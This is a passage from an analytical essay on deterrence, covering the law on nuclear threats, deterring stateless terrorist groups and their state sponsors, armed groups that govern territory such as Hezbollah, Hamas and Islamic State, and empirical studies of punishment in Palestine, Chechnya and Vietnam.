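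Wohlstetter's critics worried about that willingness. A president might use a weapon sooner if he could use it with a clearer conscience, and an enemy might not notice that the first strike had been a careful one. Accurate missiles also restore the incentive to fire first, so the moral and strategic arguments conflict on this point.

### What the law forbids

International law bans taking hostages, and the Geneva Conventions of 1949 specifically forbid it in war. But the legal definition is narrower than the strategists'. The 1979 convention against hostage-taking defines a hostage-taker as someone who seizes or detains a person and threatens to kill, injure or go on detaining them in order to compel a third party to do something. A government that aims a missile at a city has detained nobody, so Walzer's point about confinement matters more in law than in ethics.

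The rules on threatening civilians come closer. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, forbids attacks on civilians, including in reprisal, and threats of violence whose primary purpose is to spread terror among the civilian population. A government with nuclear weapons can answer that its threats are meant to deter other leaders and don't depend on frightening their citizens.

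Several nuclear states also deny that the new rules in the protocol cover nuclear weapons. The United States made this a condition when it signed in 1977, and it has never ratified the protocol. Britain and France made similar statements when they joined. Britain also kept open the possibility of reprisals if an enemy deliberately attacked British civilians. These governments accept that older rules apply to nuclear weapons, including the rule against making civilians the object of attack, but they disagree with their critics about what those rules permit.

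In an advisory opinion of July 1996, the International Court of Justice held that if using force in a given way would be illegal, so would threatening to do it. It also found that using or threatening to use nuclear weapons would generally break the law of armed conflict. But the judges could not decide whether this held in an extreme case of self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake. They split seven to seven, and the court's president settled the wording with his casting vote. The court declined to rule on the policy of deterrence.

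Critics of nuclear weapons then negotiated a treaty without that exception. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, in force since January 2021, bans using nuclear weapons or threatening to use them. It binds only states that join, and no state with nuclear weapons has joined.

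## The argument that stateless groups cannot be threatened

On 1 June 2002, President George W. Bush told graduating cadets at West Point that the promise of massive retaliation "means nothing against shadowy terrorist networks with no nation or citizens to defend". He allowed in the same speech that Cold War strategies still applied in some cases (*Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents*, 2002).

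Bush had noticed a real difference between states and terrorist groups. The White House observed in the introduction to its September 2002 national security strategy that past enemies had needed great armies and great industries to endanger America. Those industries, and the cities around them, had also given American planners something to threaten. The nineteen hijackers of September 2001 needed plane tickets, flying lessons and housing, and they expected to die.

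### Three claims about terrorists

*Deterring Terrorism* (Trager and Zagorcheva, 2005) divides the case against deterring terrorists into three claims: they are irrational and so do not weigh costs; they value their cause above anything a government could threaten; and they have no "return address", meaning no known place where retaliation could reach them or something they value. In the deterrence formula, the second claim means that L is low, and the third means that q1 is low.

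The claim that stateless groups are irrational is the easiest to answer. Armed groups usually rank their goals and choose methods that advance them, even if some of their members do not. The political scientist Robert Pape found that groups adopted suicide attacks because the attacks had worked well in coercing democracies. A threat can work on an opponent that is not perfectly rational, as long as the expected harm affects its decisions to some extent.

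Commitment to a cause is a harder problem, because prison or death will not deter someone who would accept either for it. Retaliation can help a group that hopes to provoke a government into killing bystanders, because their deaths bring in recruits. L is then negative, and a more certain punishment makes the attack more attractive.

### People with more to lose

A threat is very unlikely to deter a suicide bomber on the morning of an attack. But a large attack also needs leaders, recruiters, financiers and people to arrange travel and housing, and some of them are less committed than the bomber. A financier may have a business and a bank account that a government can find. In November 2002, American investigators said they had traced tens of millions of dollars flowing to al-Qaida, mostly from Saudi sources.

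The difficulty is often political. After Palestinian gunmen hijacked the cruise ship *Achille Lauro* in 1985, Italy released the leader of the group responsible. Trager and Zagorcheva blame American unwillingness to accept the diplomatic consequences of changing Italy's mind. A government that wants only to punish one man may reasonably decide to avoid a quarrel with an ally, but it has more reason to insist if it also wants to deter future financiers.

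Leaders of stateless groups may also want to live. *Deterring the Undeterrable* (Wilner, 2011) quotes the remark that al-Qaida's leaders are inspired by martyrdom, "but not their own". During the Palestinian uprising of 2000 to 2005, Israel gave the Palestinian Authority lists of wanted men, and some of them went into custody so that Israel would not attack them. The threat worked on these men because they could comply by going into custody.

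Trager and Zagorcheva recommended threatening people early in the preparations for an attack, when success is still doubtful. Suppose a sympathiser values a successful attack at 100. Helping is worth 90 to him on average if the attack is 90% likely to succeed, but only 10 if the plan is so new that it has a 10% chance. Fear of losing his business might outweigh 10 but not 90. But early preparations are also the hardest to detect, so the sympathiser may see little risk in helping.

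### Threatening the cause itself

Trager and Zagorcheva proposed threatening a group's cause when the group cares about little else. Most of the 42 groups that the US State Department then listed as foreign terrorist organisations were fighting mainly over local matters. The United States could stay out of a group's local conflict as long as the group did not help al-Qaida, and support the group's enemies if it did. The group's local ambitions would then serve as "an effective hostage".

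Threatening a group's goal also reduces the need for a known location to retaliate against. Without knowing where individual rebels are, the United States can send money and weapons to the government they are fighting, support the group's rivals, urge other governments to make no concessions, and restrict fundraising abroad. A group that values its goal above its members' lives should be reluctant to run even a small risk of losing it.

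The threat works only if the group still has some chance of reaching its goal. A group with no chance loses nothing more by defying the threat. Egypt may be an example. Ayman al-Zawahiri, the founder of the militant group Islamic Jihad, may have turned to foreign targets and joined Osama bin Laden partly because Egypt's government was so effective against his group.

The government must also offer something it can later withdraw. Releasing prisoners gives it little leverage over a group that does not fear capture. Staying out of a local war gives it more, because the government can enter the war whenever the group breaks the bargain.

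A government with dozens of groups to deter may lack the resources to make all its threats credible. Trager and Zagorcheva suggested that it could promise to concentrate on whichever group proved most dangerous. Each group would then have a reason to be slightly less violent than the others, and since they could not trust each other to keep to an agreed level of violence, all of them might hold back. This assumes that the groups can guess how the government ranks them, which would be difficult.

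None of this works if the two sides want exactly opposite things, because then the government has nothing to offer. Trager and Zagorcheva thought the United States had this problem only with parts of al-Qaida. A threat might persuade such a group to wait, but the group could use the time to prepare a larger attack.

### Two groups in the southern Philippines

Their main evidence came from the Moro Islamic Liberation Front (MILF), a rebel group that fought for self-rule for the Moros, the Muslims of the southern Philippines. According to Western and Asian intelligence sources, the MILF had opened its main base, Camp Abubakar, to foreign jihadists at bin Laden's request. It also had ties to Jemaah Islamiah, a Southeast Asian network. Trager and Zagorcheva linked both that network and al-Qaida to the 2002 Bali bombing, which killed more than 200 people.

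The Philippine army overran the MILF's Camp Abubakar in July 2000, but the MILF went on fighting. After September 2001, the American and Philippine governments made threats that depended on the MILF's behaviour. The United States could add the MILF to its list of terrorist organisations, which would make it harder for the group to raise money abroad. The American ambassador, Francis Ricciardone, warned that the MILF's area would lose $30 million in aid unless the group cut its links with Jemaah Islamiah. The Philippine government was also negotiating over greater autonomy, so the MILF had a political settlement to lose.

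In November 2002 the MILF promised to help the authorities arrest about 100 suspected members of al-Qaida and Jemaah Islamiah. It warned Abu Sayyaf, a smaller armed group with ties to bin Laden, to stay out of its territory. Later it gave intelligence to the army for strikes inside an MILF stronghold. The two sides had agreed in May 2002 to create an Ad Hoc Joint Action Group against criminals in MILF areas, but they did not settle how it would operate until December 2004.

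Abu Sayyaf had a few hundred members and made much of its money by kidnapping for ransom. Between January and July 2002, about 1,300 American and more than 3,000 Philippine troops took part in an operation against it. The troops killed several hundred of its members and pacified its stronghold on the island of Basilan, but most of its leaders survived and the group moved to another island, Jolo. The troops rescued one of three hostages, and the other two died. Abu Sayyaf then carried out a series of bombings, one of which killed an American soldier.

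The two cases are not a clean comparison of threats with force, because the MILF was much larger and wanted to govern, and nobody offered Abu Sayyaf a similar bargain. The MILF had also condemned the September 11 attacks and rejected the Taliban's call for a holy war against the United States, so it may have been ready to abandon al-Qaida anyway. When a group does nothing, outsiders usually cannot tell whether a threat restrained it or it never meant to act. But the MILF case avoids this problem, because the group had worked with al-Qaida and Jemaah Islamiah before and might well have done so again.

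### What happened to the MILF and Abu Sayyaf

Later events mostly support the argument about the MILF. Crisis Group's *The Philippines* (2008) reported that the government made its recent gains against Abu Sayyaf only after the MILF expelled important jihadists from mainland Mindanao in 2005. By 2008, however, the peace talks had stalled and the government had let the joint action group wither, so the MILF had less reason to protect a settlement it might never get.

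In 2014 the MILF agreed to give up its weapons in exchange for autonomy. Despite the deal, militants linked to Islamic State seized the city of Marawi in May 2017, and more than 1,100 people, mostly militants, died in five months of fighting. The new autonomous region, the Bangsamoro, began operating in March 2019 under an interim government led by the former rebels. By 2022 they had "largely contained" jihadists, according to Crisis Group (2022).

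The region held its first parliamentary election on 14 September 2026, after four postponements by Engelbrecht's count in *An historic poll puts peace to the test in the Philippines* (2026). Two rival parties linked to the MILF won 61 of the 80 seats, according to ABC News' *Former Muslim rebels lead results in first election* (2026). On 30 October the new parliament chose Abdulraof Macacua, once the MILF's military chief, to lead the regional government. Asian Journal's *Macacua elected Bangsamoro chief minister as first regular Parliament takes office* (2026) reported that he beat the MILF's chairman by 51 votes to 27. The movement is divided, but its leaders now have offices and a regional government that they could lose by returning to war.

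Trager and Zagorcheva were probably too pessimistic about what force could do to Abu Sayyaf. *Philippines*, a survey by the Singaporean research institute RSIS, describes a marked decline in the terrorist threat since 2020 and credits the army with killing leaders, encouraging fighters to surrender and denying the groups territory. Offering to accept surrender went beyond brute force, because it gave fighters a way to comply. But none of these methods depended on Abu Sayyaf having a political goal that the government could threaten.

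### The advantages of not having a state

The MILF was open to a bargain over autonomy because it wanted to govern a particular place. In *The Power of Statelessness*, an essay published by the Hoover Institution, Grygiel (2009) argued that a growing number of armed groups do not want to govern a particular place. A state needs institutions, industry and territory, and an enemy can threaten all of them. Having a state therefore becomes more dangerous for the great powers' opponents as those powers get better at destroying states. Grygiel saw the rise of al-Qaida's networks as a response to American military supremacy.

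For several centuries, staying stateless would have been a poor choice, because a group needed a state to collect taxes and equip an army. Grygiel thought that the internet, mobile phones and cheap weapons had made a state less necessary. People scattered across many countries could now recruit, raise money and plan attacks together. Some groups also had goals too extreme for any government to meet, so taking power would only disappoint their supporters. Even Hezbollah, which he thought could probably have taken over Lebanon's weak government, said in 2008 that it did not want to.

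If Grygiel is right, some groups have no fixed target for retaliation because they have chosen not to have one, much as the Scythians kept no towns for Darius to attack. Such a group might also learn to do without anything else an opponent finds to threaten.

Grygiel acknowledged that doing without a state has disadvantages. A scattered group can lose members as quickly as it gains them, because it has no territory or lasting institutions to hold them together. Small groups may fight each other, and outsiders can infiltrate them. Many networks also rely on a few well-connected people, whose deaths would badly damage the network. A threat to kill those people could work if the threatener can find them and they would rather stop than die.

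Grygiel's remedy was mainly defensive. The Department of Homeland Security's list of possible terrorist targets in the United States grew from 160 in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, and no government could guard them all. He proposed giving cities and regions more responsibility for security and dividing systems such as the electricity grid into smaller parts, so that one attack would do less harm. This approach is closer to deterrence by denial, and it does not require finding anything the attacker values.

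The disagreement is partly about which groups matter most. Grygiel accepted that many groups still wanted states, but he expected statelessness to become more attractive. Trager and Zagorcheva expected most groups to keep caring about local goals, though they accepted that threats would not work on parts of al-Qaida. The MILF's path into government suggests that the trend Grygiel expected is not universal, although the group wanted self-rule from the start.

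### Threatening the state behind the group

A group with no territory may still depend on a government that has some. At West Point, Bush also warned that dictators could secretly give weapons to terrorist allies. A dictator has a country to lose, so threatening him may be a way to restrain those allies.

Wilner argued that the result depends largely on how much the group needs its sponsor and how much the sponsor cares about the group. A sponsor can control a group only by withholding something the group cannot easily get elsewhere, and a government will more readily give up a group with which it has little in common.

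Turkey's threat against Syria in 1998 met the second condition. The Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), a Kurdish rebel group, was attacking Turkey from Syria, whose government tolerated it but shared few of its aims. Turkey massed troops on the border and threatened to invade. Syria expelled the PKK's leader, Abdullah Öcalan, and Turkish agents captured him in Kenya the following year.

The United States made similar threats after September 11. Pakistan was one of the few countries that had diplomatic relations with the Taliban, the movement that ruled most of Afghanistan and sheltered al-Qaida. Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, later said that a senior American official, Richard Armitage, had told his government to "be prepared to be bombed" if it did not cooperate. Pakistan broke with the Taliban. But the threat did not keep al-Qaida out of Pakistan entirely. In 2011 American forces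 found bin Laden living in the city of Abbottabad.

The same approach failed with the Taliban themselves. On 20 September 2001 Bush demanded that they hand over al-Qaida's leaders or share their fate. The threat was as believable as such a threat is ever likely to be, and the Taliban stood to lose their whole government. They still did not hand the leaders over, and by December the United States and its Afghan allies had driven them from power.

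Wilner thinks the United States had hardly tried to deter al-Qaida before the September 11 attacks, so he does not count them as a failure of deterrence. Trager and Zagorcheva cite a count of 2,400 terrorist incidents against the United States between 1983 and 1998, to which it responded with military force only three times. Bin Laden had taken American withdrawals from Lebanon and Somalia as signs of weakness. After the invasion of Afghanistan, Abu al-Walid al-Masri, a leading al-Qaida thinker, condemned him as a "catastrophic leader" who had misjudged American power and caused the destruction of the only purely Islamic emirate.

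Al-Masri's complaint is good evidence that some people in al-Qaida valued the Taliban's state and were sorry to lose it, but it does not show that a clearer threat before the attacks would have stopped bin Laden. He may have valued Afghanistan less or expected the Taliban to survive.

### Holding nuclear suppliers responsible

A terrorist group would have great difficulty making its own nuclear material, so deterrence might work better against a government that supplied the material than against the group. After North Korea tested a nuclear device in October 2006, Bush warned that the United States would hold it "fully accountable" for passing nuclear weapons or material to others. He was trying to give a supplier the same reason for restraint as a government considering its own nuclear attack.

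The threat depends on tracing the material after an explosion. Scientists can compare its composition with what they know about different countries' reactors and enrichment plants, but they may not have the samples they need. Libya gave the United States a sample of uranium gas from its secret nuclear programme in 2004, and years later the origin of the programme's material was still uncertain. A supplier that doubts investigators could identify it faces a lower q1, whatever the United States has threatened to do.

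Even correctly identifying the source of nuclear material may not justify retaliation. Thieves could steal material from Russia or Pakistan without any official's approval, and Wilner thought a threat to attack either country over a security lapse would not be credible. Both could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Such a threat could also give a government that lost uranium a reason to hide the loss when other countries most needed to know about it.

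Individual smugglers may be easier to deter. Wilner thought that people like A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani scientist whose network sold nuclear technology to several countries, usually act for profit. They have money and freedom to lose, and they may give up a sale if capture looks likely. Deterring them would not require a hostage as large as a country.

### When the link to a sponsor is too weak

Threatening a sponsor does little if the group can manage without it. A group with its own income and weapons may lose a safe house or a shipment when its sponsor withdraws, but keep operating. The sponsor may also have less influence than outsiders assume, so it could face punishment for attacks it tried to prevent. If the sponsor expects to be blamed either way, complying does not make it much safer.

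Some governments cannot expel a group even if they want to. Wilner cites a 2009 index in which well over 30 states lacked full control of their territory. Bombing the capital of such a country would punish officials who may have no police or soldiers in the area where the group operates. It could also weaken the government further, which would make the group safer.

The sponsor may not be a state. Moghadam and Wyss, in *Why Nonstate Actors Use Local Surrogates*, point out that armed groups, including al-Qaida and the National Patriotic Front of Liberia, have sponsored other armed groups. Tracing the money or weapons may then lead only to another organisation without a country.

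In other cases the group has so much influence that the host government no longer makes its own decisions. The British strategist Lawrence Freedman described Afghanistan under the Taliban as more a "terrorist-sponsored state" than a case of state-sponsored terrorism. Threatening such a government achieves little. But a group with this much control may also have land, buildings and supporters that it would not want to lose. *Deterring Nonstate Terrorist Groups* reports that Israeli security officials widely believe armed groups become easier to deter as they take on the features of a state.

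## Armed groups that govern people and land

Hezbollah is a good test of the Israeli belief that armed groups become easier to deter as they take on the features of a state. It had thousands of fighters, seats in parliament, schools and hospitals, and a stronghold in the Dahiya, the southern suburbs of Beirut, though it was never Lebanon's government. Wilner argued in *Deterring the Undeterrable* that threats are more effective against a group with a central leadership, political ambitions, civilian services and territory. Hamas in Gaza and Islamic State in Iraq and Syria had even more to lose, because they governed outright.

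### Hezbollah after the 2006 war

On 12 July 2006 Hezbollah fighters crossed into Israel, killed several soldiers and captured two. Israel responded with a 34-day war and flattened much of the Dahiya. About 1,200 people died in Lebanon, most of them civilians, along with about 160 Israelis. In late August Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, told Lebanese television that he would not have ordered the capture if he had known it would lead to such a war.

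If Nasrallah meant this, a clear enough threat could have deterred him. But he was speaking to people who had just lost their homes, so he had reason to sound sorry whether or not he was. Within a month he was calling the war a divine victory. Even if he was insincere, he evidently needed those people's support, which gave him a reason to care what happened to them.

In October 2008 Major General Gadi Eisenkot, who led Israel's Northern Command, warned that any village from which someone fired on Israel would suffer what the Dahiya had suffered in the 2006 bombing. "From our standpoint, these are not civilian villages, they are military bases," he said. This standing threat became known as the Dahiya doctrine. Villages cannot move, Israel had recently shown what it could do to them, and the warning implied that Israel would spare a village from which nobody fired.

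Within months Israel was at war with Hamas in Gaza, and Hezbollah stayed out. Only about half a dozen rockets came from Lebanon during that war, which Wilner attributes partly to the lesson of 2006. The border then stayed mostly quiet until 2023, with brief clashes such as one in January 2015, when Hezbollah killed two Israeli soldiers in retaliation for an air strike in Syria.

The quiet had other causes besides Israel's threat. After the 2006 war, thousands of United Nations peacekeepers and Lebanese soldiers moved into the south, and from 2013 Hezbollah was busy fighting in Syria's civil war. Hezbollah also built up an arsenal that Israel estimated at around 150,000 rockets and missiles. In 2010 Nasrallah promised to hit buildings in Tel Aviv if Israel hit the Dahiya again. By then each side was threatening the other's cities, much as in Schelling's exchange of hostages, so Hezbollah may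 have been restraining Israel as well.

### The return of war to Lebanon

On 8 October 2023, a day after Hamas attacked southern Israel, Hezbollah began firing at Israeli positions in support of Hamas. Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, said the group would stop when Israel stopped fighting in Gaza. For nearly a year both sides kept most of their fire close to the border, although tens of thousands of people on each side had to leave their homes.

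Israel could still destroy Lebanese villages, so the most likely change was that Hezbollah now had more to lose by doing nothing. Staying out would have damaged its standing with Hamas and with Iran, its main sponsor. Nasrallah also seems to have expected a limited response to a limited attack, since a threat to flatten villages over a few rockets a day is hard to believe. The threat may therefore have kept the fighting small, though it did not prevent it.

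Nasrallah's calculation failed in September 2024. Israel blew up thousands of pagers carried by Hezbollah members, and on 23 September its bombing killed more than 500 people. Four days later Israel killed Nasrallah in the Dahiya. By the time a ceasefire began on 27 November, Lebanon's health ministry had counted nearly 4,000 deaths since October 2023.

Throughout 2025 Hezbollah held its fire almost completely, but Israel kept troops in southern Lebanon and continued to bomb. Israel justified this by saying that Hezbollah was rearming in breach of the ceasefire. Hezbollah could reply that holding its fire had not ended Israel's attacks.

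By June 2026 Israel and Hezbollah were fighting heavily again, during a wider war that pitted the United States and Israel against Iran. Israel and Lebanon announced a conditional ceasefire on 3 June, but Al-Monitor's *Israeli strikes in south Lebanon continue despite US-brokered ceasefire* reported air strikes on dozens of towns and villages the next day. On 19 June an exchange of fire killed at least 47 people in Lebanon and four Israeli soldiers. Ya Libnan's *Fighting persists in Lebanon after Hezbollah violated the ceasefire deal with Israel* (2026) reported that Israeli strikes killed at least seven more people the following day, hours after reports of another ceasefire.

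Each side accused the other of breaking the agreement. Hezbollah alleged that Israeli soldiers had fired automatic weapons at civilians near Nabatiya, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Hezbollah claims ceasefire violation as Israel, Lebanon resume negotiations*. On 5 August the Israeli army told residents of the southern town of Mansouri to leave, and resumed its strikes in response to what it called a "blatant violation" by Hezbollah. Hürriyet Daily News' *Israel resumes Lebanon strikes as talks underway in Rome* described the message to Mansouri as the first evacuation warning in weeks.

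Israeli and Lebanese officials were meeting in Rome at the time, and Lebanon was asking Israel to withdraw from the south in phases. Prentis (2026), in *Israeli army strikes southern Lebanon in response to alleged ceasefire breach*, reported that the strikes ended the talks. The Lebanese government could promise calm, but it did not control Hezbollah's fighters, so people in Mansouri could lose their homes over a breach that neither they nor their government had committed.

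### Hamas and the government of Gaza

Hamas won the Palestinian election of 2006 and took Gaza by force in June 2007. It then ran ministries, courts and police for about two million people, in a territory that Israel could bomb and largely seal off. It survived several wars with Israel between 2008 and 2021, and many Israeli officials came to believe that its leaders mainly wanted to stay in power.

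Israel had long relied on direct threats against Hamas. The analyst Shmuel Bar, whom Wilner cites, found that Israel had some success restraining Hezbollah and the Palestinian movement Fatah by punishing the governments they depended on. This worked much less well with Hamas, the most independent of the three. After the 2021 war, Israel added incentives. By 2023 it was letting about 18,000 Gazans cross the border to work and allowing Qatar to send money for poor families. Israel could withdraw both if Hamas attacked.

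Hamas seemed to respond as Israel hoped. It stayed out when Israel fought Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller group in Gaza, in August 2022 and May 2023. About a week before the attack of 7 October 2023, Israel's national security adviser, Tzachi Hanegbi, said on the radio that Hamas was very restrained and understood the consequences of further defiance.

On 7 October several thousand fighters led by Hamas broke through the border fence, killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostages back to Gaza. Minutes of Hamas leaders' meetings, which Israeli soldiers captured and American newspapers later published, suggest that much of the earlier restraint, which Israel had attributed to deterrence, was deception. The leaders had avoided smaller clashes so that Israel would think they wanted calm while they prepared the attack.

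Governing may also have mattered less to Hamas than Israel assumed. Khalil al-Hayya, a senior leader, told an interviewer in November 2023 that the group's goal was not to run Gaza and bring it water and electricity. He had a motive to justify the October 7 attack, but his remark fits what Hamas did. In February 2025 another leader, Mousa Abu Marzouk, told American reporters that he would not have supported the attack if he had known what it would bring. Hamas said his remarks did not represent its position. If he was sincere, at least one Hamas leader did value what Gaza had lost and had misjudged the risk, as Nasrallah said he himself had done in 2006.

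Territory also made the attack possible. In Gaza, Hamas could collect taxes, train thousands of men, build rockets and dig hundreds of kilometres of tunnels. A group in hiding could not have done any of this on that scale. Holding land gives a group's enemies more to threaten, but it also lets the group attempt much larger attacks. By the ceasefire of October 2025, Gaza's health ministry had counted more than 67,000 dead, and Hamas had not given up its weapons.

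### Islamic State with and without land

Islamic State captured Mosul, one of Iraq's largest cities, in June 2014 and declared a caliphate. According to the American-led coalition that fought it, the group ruled nearly eight million people at its height and held about 110,000 square kilometres of Iraq and Syria. It taxed businesses, sold oil and ran courts. If having more to lose makes a group more cautious, these gains should have made Islamic State very cautious.

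Instead, it killed American hostages on camera to demand an end to air strikes and told its followers to kill Westerners wherever they could. In November 2015 its attackers killed 130 people in and around Paris.

Islamic State probably had little to gain from caution. In September 2014, more than a year before the Paris attack, President Barack Obama announced that the United States would "degrade and ultimately destroy" the group. Its leaders could reasonably expect to lose their territory whether or not they attacked Europe. This cannot fully explain their lack of restraint, though, because the group was already massacring and enslaving Yazidis, a religious minority in Iraq, when the American strikes began.

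One small branch of Islamic State behaved differently. It held land in Syria beside the Israeli-occupied Golan Heights until 2018 and rarely attacked Israel, which mostly left it alone. Moshe Ya'alon, a former Israeli defence minister, said in 2017 that the branch's fighters had once fired at Israeli forces and immediately apologised. One politician's remark is weak evidence, but it suggests that a branch of Islamic State could refrain from attacking an enemy that was willing to leave it in place.

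In May 2016, as Islamic State was losing territory, its spokesman Abu Muhammad al-Adnani said that losing cities would not mean defeat, because the group had survived in the desert without any. The Scythian king Idanthyrsus had told Darius much the same about his own people. Islamic State still fought for nine months to keep Mosul, and it forced thousands of civilians to stay near its fighters as human shields. It clearly valued the city but was willing to sacrifice its inhabitants to hold it.

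Islamic State lost its last village in March 2019 and went back to ambushes and bombings. It organised fewer attacks in Europe from Syria, mainly because brute force had deprived it of planners, money and bases, rather than because it was deterred. Its Afghan branch held hardly any land when it attacked a concert hall near Moscow in March 2024, killing more than 140 people. Losing territory weakened Islamic State but did not make what remained of it easier to threaten.

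### Three ways a threat to people can fail

A threat to the people a group rules can fail because the group does not value them, because it gains when they are harmed, or because they will suffer whatever the group does. In the deterrence formula, the loss L is close to zero if the group is indifferent and negative if it gains. If the people will suffer anyway, q0 is almost as high as q1. The group attacks in all three cases, so outsiders can easily confuse them, but each calls for a different response.

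Some of Hamas's conduct looks like indifference to the safety of civilians. In October 2023, Abu Marzouk was asked why Hamas had built so many tunnels but no shelters for civilians. He said the tunnels were to protect its fighters, and that looking after civilians was the responsibility of the United Nations and Israel. Threatening more civilians would do little to restrain leaders who thought this way. To deter them, a government would have to threaten something else, such as their lives or their hold on power.

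Other evidence suggests that Hamas expected to gain from Israel's response. In messages that American reporters obtained, Yahya Sinwar, who led the group in Gaza, described civilian deaths as "necessary sacrifices". Deaths in Gaza turned opinion in many countries against Israel, and a leader who values that outcome may welcome a harsher response. The best policy against such a leader is to avoid causing civilian deaths, which is difficult for a government whose own citizens have just been killed.

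If people suffer whether or not the group complies, the group may care about them and still see no reason to stop. Gazans had lived under an Israeli and Egyptian blockade since 2007, even in years when Hamas fired few rockets. The work permits made compliance more valuable, but most families never received one. A threatener can give the group more reason to stop by keeping its promise to spare those who comply. It may be reluctant to keep that promise if the group is using the quiet to rearm, as Israel said Hezbollah was doing in 2025.

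More than one explanation can be true of the same group, and its leaders may disagree. Their statements in interviews are also weak evidence, because they are usually trying to persuade somebody. Several researchers have instead measured what armed groups did after a government punished the people around them.

### Demolished houses

In the second Palestinian uprising, which began in 2000, Israel could not punish a suicide bomber after an attack, but it could demolish his family's house. Its army also demolished houses as a precaution because of where they stood, regardless of who lived in them, for example to clear land along Gaza's border with Egypt. A family could try to avoid a punitive demolition by keeping its members out of attacks, but it had no way to prevent a precautionary one.

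Benmelech, Berrebi and Klor (2015), in *Counter-Suicide-Terrorism*, used this difference to compare selective with indiscriminate punishment. They studied 150 suicide attackers and 628 punitive demolitions across 16 Palestinian districts from October 2000 to December 2005. The demolitions left about 4,000 people without their homes. Because violent districts had more attackers and more demolitions, the researchers compared each district with itself at other times and adjusted for year-to-year changes that affected every district.

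Each additional punitive demolition in a district reduced the expected number of suicide attackers from that district in the following month by about 6%. An increase of one standard deviation, or about two houses, reduced it by 11.7%. Each additional precautionary demolition raised the expected number by about 5%, and an increase of one standard deviation, or about eight houses, raised it by 48.7%.

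The deterrence formula predicts this pattern, but the result for precautionary demolitions is fragile. The researchers had data on them only for 2004 and 2005, when there were 28 suicide attackers. The effect was statistically significant across districts only when they left out Rafah, a town on the Egyptian border where the army demolished hundreds of houses. Across individual towns and villages, it was not significant even without Rafah.

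The result for punitive demolitions held up under many more checks. In one, the researchers excluded demolitions soon after an attack, when the army was also likely to be raiding the area, and the estimate hardly changed. Some Israeli officials also reported that relatives of would-be bombers had contacted the army to stop an attack and save the family home.

But the effect was small in absolute terms. An average district produced about 0.15 suicide attackers a month, so a 6% reduction means one attacker prevented for about every 110 houses demolished. Each demolition would prevent more attackers in the most violent districts, where the army carried out most of the demolitions. The study also covered only suicide attacks, and Benmelech and colleagues warned that demolitions might increase other kinds of attack.

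The effect also faded after a month and did not spread to neighbouring districts. This is odd if people were calculating the risk to their families, because everyone knew the policy was still in force everywhere. The researchers suggested that potential attackers were short-sighted, or that seeing a ruined house every day left people too humiliated to act. They concluded that political causes did more than military measures to start and end such campaigns.

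Israel largely stopped punitive demolitions in 2005 after a military committee advised against them, and resumed them in 2014. Udi Shani, the general who led the committee, told The New Republic that the committee had never determined that demolitions failed to deter. Most of the military and security professionals wanted to continue them, but the committee also weighed public relations and morality.

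### Shelled villages in Chechnya

Russian forces in Chechnya used artillery to punish people even less selectively. They were fighting separatist rebels there from 2000 to 2005, and soldiers at the Shali base fired at random times and places to make it dangerous for rebels to move around. Soldiers at another base, Khankala, often fired because they were drunk. In *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?*, Lyall (2009) treated this shelling as close to a natural experiment.

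For each of 159 artillery strikes on or near a village, he found another village that had not been shelled at the time but was similar in size, poverty, altitude, recent rebel attacks and recent Russian raids. He then counted rebel attacks in the 90 days before and after each strike.

| Villages | Average attacks in the 90 days before | Average attacks in the 90 days after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
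| Shelled | 2.11 | 1.50 | −0.61 |
| Not shelled | 2.15 | 2.05 | −0.10 |

Attacks fell by an average of 0.51 more per village in the shelled villages than in those that were not shelled, a reduction of about 24%. Most earlier research had suggested the opposite, and one review had cited at least 100 studies in which indiscriminate violence backfired. The shelling prevented an estimated 81 attacks and 71 deaths among Russian soldiers and their Chechen allies, but it killed at least 265 people.

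The drop in attacks is compatible with the argument that indiscriminate punishment cannot deter, because attacks can fall for other reasons. If shells fell at random, a village gained no safety by keeping rebels out, so q1 and q0 were about equal. But the shelling may have disrupted the rebels' supplies and movements, or turned villagers against rebels who could not protect them. Villagers may also have wrongly believed that the shelling was a response to something they could control.

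Some critics doubted that the shelling was random. Duck of Minerva's *The Logic of Violence in Counterinsurgency* (2009), a blog post, based this doubt on the writer's limited knowledge of American artillery procedures. Lyall had good evidence that the shelling was random. The strikes were spread evenly over the days of the week, and a village's size, wealth or altitude predicted them barely better than chance.

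The 90-day limit is a more serious problem. *Random or Retributive?* (2016) used detailed accounts from Chechen villages to argue that the reaction came later. After random violence, rebels became more active in the same area, but only after six months or more. When the violence was revenge for rebel actions, local men waited at least nine months and struck in other areas to avoid bringing more punishment on their own villages. Lyall found no sign of attacks moving to nearby villages, but he checked only the same 90 days.

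Inkstick's *A Desert Called Peace Part II* describes a study by Zhukov that followed Chechnya from 2000 to 2012 and checked the results against conflicts in 71 other countries. Zhukov found that a government did worst when it used some repression but not enough to stop the rebels from escalating. This could help explain why some studies find that violence suppresses a rebellion and others find that it feeds one. A government that begins with limited violence may therefore feel pressure to use much more.

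### Bombed villages in Vietnam

American bombing in South Vietnam strengthened the rebels it was meant to weaken, according to *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (Dell and Querubin, 2017). The United States used a computer to score each hamlet's security from 1 to 5, based on answers to 169 questions, and planners consulted the scores when choosing where to bomb. The computer rounded each score to a whole number before printing it. Two hamlets with almost identical scores could therefore be rounded to different numbers, and the one rounded down was more likely to be bombed.

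Dell and Querubin compared hamlets just above and below these thresholds. Going from no bombing to the average amount raised the chance that a village had a squad of local communist guerrillas by 27 percentage points, compared with a sample average of 38%. The chance of a communist attack rose by 9 points, and the chance that the local government collected taxes fell by 25 points. During a trial in 1969, the computer calculated scores but planners did not receive them. The thresholds made no difference in that period, which is good evidence that the bombing caused the effects.

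Bombing a hamlet also made further bombing more likely, because it made the hamlet less secure and so lowered its next score. Families there had little reason to think that siding with the government would keep them safe.

Vietnam and Chechnya differed in ways that may account for the opposite results. The Vietnamese communists had North Vietnam's support and could recruit people angered by the bombing. In Chechnya the number of active rebels fell from at least 10,000 at the start of the war to between 500 and 750 by 2005, so villagers who wanted revenge had fewer rebels to join. Dell and Querubin also followed their hamlets for longer than 90 days. Neither study can show what would happen to a group like Hamas, which rules the people its enemy is bombing.

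### The ban on collective punishment

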